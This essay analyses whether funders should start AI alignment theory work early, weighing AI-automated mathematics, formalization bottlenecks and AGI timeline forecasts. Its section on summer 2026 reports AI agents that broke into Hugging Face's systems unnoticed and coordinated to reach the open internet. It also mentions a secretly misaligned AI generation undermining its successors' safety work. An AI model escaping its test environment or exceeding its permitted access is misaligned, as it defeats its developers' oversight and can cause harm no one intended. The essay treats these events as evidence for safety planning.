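The inequality also leaves out everything that happens before the deadline. People already use AI systems to write code and act on their behalf, and work done in ten years can't protect anyone from a failure next year. Let P be the value of protection in the meantime, in the same units as G and E. Theory should then come first only if

G > (1 − k) × E + P

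With the earlier numbers and a k of 90 percent, theory comes first as long as P is below 3 in 10,000. When estimating P, a funder should count only the protection that developers wouldn't pay for themselves. Companies have commercial reasons to deal with jailbreaks and sycophancy, so P may be small for those and larger for failures that customers don't notice.

Empirical work can improve a model's safety quickly. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 percent of the safety gap on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on that same audit, so the scores aren't evidence that the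 two versions are equally safe overall.

Early experiments may also be necessary for buying research from AI systems later. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. If the first generation is secretly misaligned, it can undermine the work on all its successors. A funder who plans to rely on a thousand automated researchers in ten years therefore needs someone to align their predecessors first. The generations also come one after another, so the plan itself requires serial time.

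Late funding achieves the most if good tests already exist. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can work on without merely learning to pass them. Finding out whether a test predicts how a model behaves in real use takes time, particularly when a failure is rare or takes weeks to appear. So a funder who puts theory first should probably still pay for new tests and slow experiments now, and leave the search for the best training method on existing tests until later.

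## Whether AI systems can shorten theoretical work

AI agents do best at empirical work when a program can score each attempt. A computer can similarly check a proof written in a suitable formal language, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics this year. Whether they reduce a theory's minimum duration, D, depends on how much of that time is spent on proofs.

A theoretical program has roughly five stages. Someone chooses a question, turns it into a precise statement (formalization), and proves or disproves the statement. Other people then check the proof and absorb the result, meaning they understand it well enough to use it or build on it. ARC took about three years to formalize its question about eliciting latent knowledge as a precise conjecture, and until then even a perfect theorem prover would have had no statement to prove.

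### What AI systems have proved

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalog of Erdős's problems, chose problems he considered significant and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

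Writing in Lean makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. These raised the number of problems solved from 2 to 5, and total spending from about $20,000 for the original run to more than $220,000 across all attempts. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but 172 attempts on other problems all failed.

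A stronger model seems to have helped more than extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release on October 6. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which belongs to theoretical computer science, as debate theory does. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published only results it considered significant and hasn't listed the thousands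 of problems the model failed to solve, so the release doesn't give a success rate.

For the serial argument, it matters whether AI systems reason faster or only make more attempts at once. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is some evidence of faster reasoning. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and it has been open for almost 90 years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports the company's claim that a model found a solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours on formalization and verification. Many steps in a proof of that size depend on earlier ones, so the model must have worked through a long chain of steps quickly.

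How much of the chain was the model's own is disputed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas, and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This proof also extends earlier work, in this case techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If he is right, most of the delay came from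 having too few people on the problem, and this is another case in which a long history overstates D. But Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that a solution is far off. So far AI has shortened the part of the problem for which someone had already found a promising route.

### How reliable the results are

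OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts after a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the majority of results without a Lean proof.

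Independent checking has found more mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that its AI reviewing tool, OSVerify, found a nontrivial error in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that human experts confirmed the errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the main conclusions still held after revision. All eleven preprints claimed major results, so they aren't a random sample of AI-written mathematics.

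Running more AI reviews doesn't reliably catch errors that earlier reviews missed. In a case from the *Notes*, twelve rounds of checks by three leading AI systems found nothing wrong with a draft proof, and then OSVerify found an error that affected three places. If each round had an independent 50 percent chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 times. Either each round was much less likely than that to catch it, or the rounds tended to miss the same kinds of error.

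Checking a proof in Lean removes most of the uncertainty about whether it is correct, provided that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. Five physicists reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof by checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the actual problem. Two weeks after the announcement, they said they were satisfied, though they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Machine checking could cut years from work on a theory as large as the classification of finite simple groups, whose last serious gap took 24 years to close.

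A Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument it was translated from is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. A written proof correctly claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, but wrongly factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to turn this argument into Lean, Astra produced a proof with the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², which Lean accepted even though the written proof was wrong.

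Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters more to someone who wants to reuse an intermediate step, because a computer may not have checked the version in the paper.

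Experts also haven't confirmed some of the results that have Lean proofs. OpenAI says it has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain logic problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the group due to verify and explain the work includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

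Absorbing the results will probably take much longer than producing them did. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant to him, one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). A senior mathematician quoted by Information Age found one of his favorite problems among those solved, but said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper away as unintelligible. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of results for ideas that others could reuse, but left the validity and novelty of those ideas for later study.

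Theorists could perhaps use a verified lemma in alignment theory without understanding its proof, as group theorists used the classification of finite simple groups for decades. But developers applying the theory to a real AI system would need to understand at least its definitions and assumptions.

### Why choosing and defining the problem is harder

Even the translation of finished mathematics into Lean often goes wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. After people had translated and reviewed the statements, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. AI systems are useful for this work, since they found these problems and one of them had translated the proofs of 40 of the 50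 theorems by early October.

Formalization in alignment is different because there is no precise original to compare the result with. For example, if somebody defines deception as stating something one believes to be false, a computer can check every theorem about that definition, but the checks won't show that a system might deceive people just as badly by leaving things out.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers formalization and judging which research directions matter to be the main bottlenecks. AI is rapidly automating well-specified work, such as running an experiment or proving a lemma by a known strategy. But three of the five research agendas that Africa examines lack the right precise questions. An AI could suggest 20 ways to define a "persona" in a language model, but someone still has to decide which one captures the concern. Africa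 expects AI to make formalization about twice as productive, with no sudden jump before roughly September 2027.

That estimate rests on little evidence. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin and asks whether anyone knows of a good benchmark. Africa also tentatively expected automation of well-scoped theory to lag 6 to 12 months behind automation of empirical machine learning. The mathematical results since then make this lag look doubtful, and forecasts about formalization could also be too cautious.

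The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason in 2025 to expect a lasting difference. He uses "conceptual research" for work that people can't evaluate much with experiments or formal methods, whatever kind of thinking went into it. General relativity doesn't count, because people could check it against Mercury's orbit and work through its mathematics. Such checks can settle arguments and give developers something to reward in training. Without them, people have to rely on judgment, and Carlsmith thinks people have a worse record in fields such as philosophy and futurism than in ordinary science.

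Much of alignment looks to him like ordinary science, which doesn't have this problem, and he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances of the uncheckable kind. One critic replied that even when ideas can be checked, researchers can't tell what an AI has overlooked. If they ask it what a theory is missing, they can usually check anything it names, but not an answer that nothing is missing. A training method might therefore reward an AI for the flaws it finds without revealing how many it overlooks.

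### Whether cheap proofs favor safety

In May 2026 a LessWrong writer named Kumar argued for putting much more money into AI mathematics for safety. Kumar expected that by early 2027 an AI would prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than anyone except perhaps a single expert on the problem. AI's mathematical ability also seemed to be growing faster than its ability to do AI research. People's ability to verify AI systems could therefore improve faster, for a time, than their ability to build them. In worlds where alignment is hard, this would make it less hard, because guarantees would be easier to obtain.

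AI help with theory might favor safety over capabilities because the two fields make progress differently. Developers can improve an AI's abilities with little theory, by trying many things and keeping whatever works. Safety needs methods that work every time, so it should gain more from proof. This argument seems plausible, but a better theory of training could also make AI systems more capable, and people who want safety couldn't stop others from using it that way.

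Kumar knew of almost nobody building tools that could use more than $100 million of computing to produce mathematics useful for safety. An AI-generated estimate put total investment in the relevant organizations at $105 million to $145 million. But Kumar thought shortages of talent and institutional capacity limited the work more than a shortage of money did. So a funder who agrees that the area is neglected could still have trouble spending much on it quickly.

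Critics replied that the bottleneck comes before formalization, when researchers have a worry but lack the concepts to state it. One critic believes there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. That is probably too strong if debate is a good approach, since UK AISI's list contains precise open problems about debate, but otherwise the critic may be nearly right.

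Kumar agreed that some problems are too far from a usable definition to work on now, but thought others were closer, such as breaking a neural network into circuits that people can understand. Faster proofs could also help theorists develop concepts, because they could quickly find out what a proposed definition implies. How much this helps depends on how theorists discover that a definition is bad.

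### A ten-year program with faster proof

Suppose a program takes 10 years: 3 for choosing the question, 2 for formalization, 3 for proof, 1 for checking and 1 for absorbing the result. If AI makes proof a hundred times as fast and changes nothing else, the proof stage falls from 3 years to 11 days. The program then takes 7.03 years, and making proof even faster could save at most another 11 days.

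The total depends much more on whether AI also speeds up the choice of question:

| Speedup in choosing the question | Years spent choosing the question | Years for the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7.03 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 5.53 |
| 3 times | 1 | 5.03 |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 0.03 | 4.06 |

If AI doubled the speed of both choosing the question and formalization, the program would take 4.53 years. Africa expects roughly that speedup for formalization. Even a hundredfold speedup at both stages would leave about four years of formalization, checking and absorption.

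These durations are invented, and no one has measured how theoretical work divides among the stages. A program with a clear question from the beginning would gain far more. If proof took 8 of the 10 years, as might be true of something like the classification of finite simple groups, a hundredfold speedup would cut the total to 2.08 years. If the speedup comes mostly from running more copies, Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort could make the gain smaller than in these calculations.

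Theorists go back and forth between the stages that the example treats as separate. Suppose the 3 years spent choosing the question consist of six attempts, each with two months of thought and four months of working out consequences before a flaw appears. If AI works out the consequences a hundred times as fast, the six attempts take about a year, and the whole program takes about five. This speedup comes entirely from faster proof, with no improvement in the AI's judgment, but it occurs only if the flaws show up as bad theorems. When a definition fails because it leaves out something people care about, somebody has to notice the omission, and faster proof may not help with that.

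### What to start early

Paying people to prove known statements now is less useful if proofs will be faster later. In the example, three years of human work on the proof would save 11 days later. The exceptions are proofs that show whether a definition is good, and proofs people write as part of their training, since a late program will need people who understand the field. Translating background mathematics into Lean isn't urgent either, even when it runs to a million lines, because AI systems can do it late in the program.

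Faster proof doesn't reduce the value of an early start on the whole program in the same way. If the funder would otherwise wait 5 years, starting the original program now helps when the deadline is 10 to 15 years away. With fast proof, that range becomes about 7 to 12 years. A funder who expects the deadline in 13 years can now wait. One who expects it in 8 years would previously have been right to dismiss the program as too slow, but now has a reason to begin.

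If the deadline is 8 years away and nobody does anything for 5 years, only 3 years are left for a program that needs 7.03, and it fails. If a small team spends those 5 years choosing the question and formalizing it, only 2.03 years of work remain, and the program can finish in time. This requires the fast prover to exist by year 5. It also requires the team to have picked the right question, because otherwise the AI systems would prove theorems that nobody needs.

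That risk is a reason to prepare several definitions of the same concern, along with examples that each should handle and reasons for rejecting earlier definitions. The errors in the *Annals* statements suggest that careful people will also get some details wrong, so others need to review what they write.

### If AI systems learn to choose the questions too

AI systems may soon take over these stages as well, in which case definitions prepared now would save little time. Some mathematicians already suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the questions it answered, because they doubt anyone at the company thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. Africa also allows that research taste might be something a system can search for, and that reasoning abilities could improve suddenly.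 Companies have a commercial reason to teach AI conceptual thinking, since ordinary science needs it.

If all five stages became a hundred times as fast, the ten-year program would take about five weeks, and serial research time would no longer be a reason to begin early. If people still needed a full year to absorb the result, the program would take about 1.1 years.

An AI's ability to pose good questions in mathematics is only weak evidence that it can pose good ones about alignment, though. Experts can judge a mathematical question partly by the theorem it leads to. Kirgis and colleagues' agents chose their experiments badly on open-ended questions that lacked such a test. And if people can't yet trust an AI to define alignment, they could compare its proposals with definitions they had already worked out.

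A funder can account for this by multiplying the expected gain from an early start by the chance that AI systems won't be able to do the preparatory work before the deadline, or that people won't be able to trust them with it by then. At 50 percent, the 4 in 10,000 from the earlier illustration becomes 2 in 10,000. At 10 percent, it becomes 0.4 in 10,000, and the same money would then probably achieve more if spent on tests and slow experiments.

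## How much time forecasters think is left

Forecasters predict when AI will reach some milestone rather than predicting T directly. Their median dates range from 2028 to 2098 because they have chosen such different milestones.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their median dates for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In August the group reported slightly earlier dates again. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving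 by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

By then the group preferred a new method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo guesses that engineers at the leading companies work twice as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 100%. He expects the gain to double every 5 months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so a simple version of the method gives a date of about May 2028. The date moves to about May 2029 if AI makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast today, which is the highest figure in a study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. If Kokotajlo's starting point is right but the gain doubles every 10 months, the date is early 2030.

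Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods and admit they may have leaned toward their existing views.

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates, but for more demanding milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert on its panel gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The panel's median date applies only if that happens.

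AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 56 years earlier than the median forecast for automating every occupation, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of this gap probably comes from the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. Only 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and the sample probably includes too few from the leading companies, which now publish less.

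Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, uses a definition of AGI that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that including robotics could make the milestone harder to reach than automating remote work, but that leaving out long projects and new scientific insights could make it too easy. Metaculus's median as of September 4, which a reader of the August update gave to the AI Futures Project, was close to the October 2032 median that Metaculus listed in July.

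The newest figures come from an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. They took AGI to mean a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22 percent of them think it already exists.

### Which date comes closest to T

People need a theory of alignment before anyone builds an AI that could take over if its goals were wrong. An automated coder might not be able to take over, but it could speed up AI research and so bring forward the arrival of an AI that could. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone probably comes too late, because a company could have a dangerous system in its own data centers before it offers one for sale at a reasonable price. AI Impacts' milestone also includes physical work, and an AI could be dangerous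 without being able to do it.

The closest match is in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay Ord published in March 2026. He forecasts transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is also fairly close.

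| Forecast | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2030 |
| Cybernews poll | AGI | October 2026 | 3 to 5 years away |
| Metaculus | AGI, including robotics | September 2026 | February 2033 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | March 2026 | 2038 |
| AI Impacts | Every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
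| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI on sale to the public | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

Ord's forecast is one person's judgment, so a funder shouldn't rely on it alone. Both early and late forecasters have made errors that can be checked. By its own grading, the AI Futures Project finds that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to underestimate the pace of progress. In April and May, its median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result holds up, AI did it 14 years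 before that date.

### Three forecasts and three durations

Kokotajlo, Ord and the Forecasting Research Institute have published enough of their distributions to apply the condition D ≤ T < D + d, where T is the time left until the deadline. Suppose a theory program takes at least 10 years (D), and a funder could start it at the beginning of 2027 or put it off for 3 years (d). Starting early then changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between the start of 2037 and the start of 2040.

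The calculation uses these points:

- Kokotajlo, for AI that matches top experts: 28 percent by January 2029, 50 percent by the middle of 2030, 63 percent by January 2033, 76 percent by January 2037 and 90 percent by about 2051. Ord's essay gives most of these by US presidential term.
- Ord, for transformative AI: 10 percent within 3 years of March 2026, 20 percent within 5 years, 50 percent by 2038 and 90 percent within 100 years.
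- The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for AGI: 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. These are the panel's conditional figures multiplied by its 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

The calculation spreads the probability evenly over the years between the points. After 2038, it spreads Ord's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale instead, because his curve gives later years less probability. It spreads Kokotajlo's last 10 percent over the 50 years after 2050. A difference of a percentage point or two between entries is therefore not meaningful.

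| Forecast | Minimum duration | Too late even if work starts now | Early start changes the outcome | In time even after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 3 years | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Kokotajlo | 10 years | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Kokotajlo | 25 years | 90% | under 1% | 9% |
| Ord | 3 years | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| Ord | 10 years | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| Ord | 25 years | 64% | 2% | 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 3 years | 5% | 5% | 91% |
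| Forecasting Research Institute | 10 years | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 25 years | 41% | 4% | 55% |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, a 25-year program would almost certainly finish too late, and even a 10-year program usually would, so an early start matters only for short programs. These figures date from March. In April he moved his median for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, so his current forecast probably leaves less time for theoretical work.

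Under the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast, a 3-year program could almost always start later and still finish before the deadline. Delay is riskier for longer programs, but the forecast is so broad that the deadline has at most about a 5 percent chance of falling in any given 3-year period. An early start helps most when the deadline comes soon after the program could finish, and a funder using this forecast can't expect that timing for a program of any particular length.

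For a 10-year program, the estimated gain from starting early varies by less than a factor of three across the forecasts. Ord's forecast gives 8 percent, the figure used in the earlier illustration, where starting early raised the chance of a good outcome by 4 in 10,000. The gain is about 1.5 in 10,000 with Kokotajlo's forecast and about 2.3 in 10,000 with the Forecasting Research Institute's. The choice of forecast therefore matters less than the chance that theorists are working on the right problem, estimates of which could easily differ by a factor of ten. The cost is also lower than in the earlier illustration, because 20 theorists cost $12 million for 3 years, compared with $40 million for ten.

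A longer delay is riskier. If the funder would otherwise wait 10 years, starting a 10-year program early has a 10 percent chance of changing the outcome on Kokotajlo's forecast, 16 percent on Ord's and 17 percent on the Forecasting Research Institute's.

Because developers also need time to adopt a theory, a 7-year research program with 3 years of adoption belongs in the 10-year rows.

### Planning across a wide range of dates

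Ord thinks it is a mistake to pick a side between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and he sees no good reason to be confident that one of them is right. Many of the experts are also less certain than their median forecasts suggest. Kokotajlo's distribution in the essay peaks in 2028, but he gives AI that matches top experts only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then and a 10 percent chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range without waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here.

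Some of this planning should hedge against AI arriving soon, when people are least prepared. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little of this, but that people who already work on AI risk may do too much. He thinks they probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students and doing foundational research. His example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have had without a deadline. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, he guesses that it remains their best option about half the time after considering them.

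By the same reasoning, a 10-year theory program started now keeps about 56 percent of its value on Ord's forecast, and a 25-year program about 36 percent. These percentages look far better for theory than the 8 and 2 percent in the table because Ord compares writing the book with never writing it, while the table compares starting a program now with starting it in 3 years. Ord's comparison is the relevant one if nobody would fund the program later, which could happen if the few people able to do the work move to other fields, or if a funder who puts the decision off never returns to it.

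Work that is useful only if AI comes late also needs to fit the conditions at that time. Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models, and that by 2035 the technology and the leading companies may have changed again. A long research program should therefore avoid theory tied to the details of today's models.

A late deadline also gives other people time to work on the problem. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates the community would be between 2.6 and 9.3 times as large after ten years. Money spent early to prepare for a late deadline should therefore go to the steps that a larger field couldn't speed up.

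One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over fairly well to long ones, but work aimed at long timelines to carry over less well to short ones. This seems right for safety tests and trained staff. It is less clear for theory that requires a long period of serial research, because a field that always plans for the next three years may never begin a ten-year program.

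### Whether the summer of 2026 was the warning

The fourth premise of the serial argument is that clear evidence that people need theory will come when T is already smaller than D. The events of July to September 2026 are the first serious test of this premise.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running the test. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, adds that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and that other developers soon reported similar incidents. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence.

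Developers also paused some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company halted some of the training behind its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

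These events are clear evidence that AI agents can do serious harm that their developers neither intend nor notice, but much weaker evidence that experiments can't solve the problem. Developers could respond with stronger isolation, better monitoring and training against this kind of behavior, none of which needs a new theory of goals. A clear warning in support of the serial argument would be something like a series of these fixes that work in tests and then fail in use, for reasons nobody can explain. That has not happened, so a funder waiting for evidence about theory in particular does not have it yet, and T will be smaller when it comes.

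Some funders may accept the summer's incidents as sufficient warning. For them, the "too late even if work starts now" column gives the probability that the warning came too late. For a 10-year program, this is 76 percent on Kokotajlo's forecast, 44 percent on Ord's and 15 percent on the Forecasting Research Institute's. For a 3-year program, the warning probably came in time on all three forecasts. So the fourth premise is plausible for long programs but doubtful for short ones. If the premise is true of a 10-year program, the early start had to come before 2026, and money spent today is already late. In 2024, MIRI reached a similar conclusion about the whole field.

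T can also become too short without any dramatic event. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task was 45 years away, so someone planning a 25-year program could have thought there were 20 years to spare. Eight years later, the median was 18 years away, 7 years less than the program needs. Portfolio notes that the largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved from 2059 to 2047. A 25-year program had a margin of 12 years in 2022 and none a year later, so a funder who decided in 2022 to check again in a few years would have checked too late.

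There is little sign so far that the incidents have brought more money to theory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by calling for slower development and outside evaluators. UK AISI said in August, after OpenAI's disclosure, that another program like the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026. But only three months have passed, and private funders may have changed their plans without saying so.

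The incidents could affect T more than funding. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would push its dates back. A pause of a few weeks makes no difference to a 10-year program. But if a slowdown began at once and added 5 years to every date in Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance that a 10-year program is too late even if it starts now would fall from 76 to 58 percent. The chance that an early start changes the outcome would rise from 3 to 12 percent. Someone who shares his forecast therefore has more reason to fund long theoretical work if they also expect a slowdown. On the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast, the same slowdown would leave the chance that an early start changes the outcome at about 5 percent.
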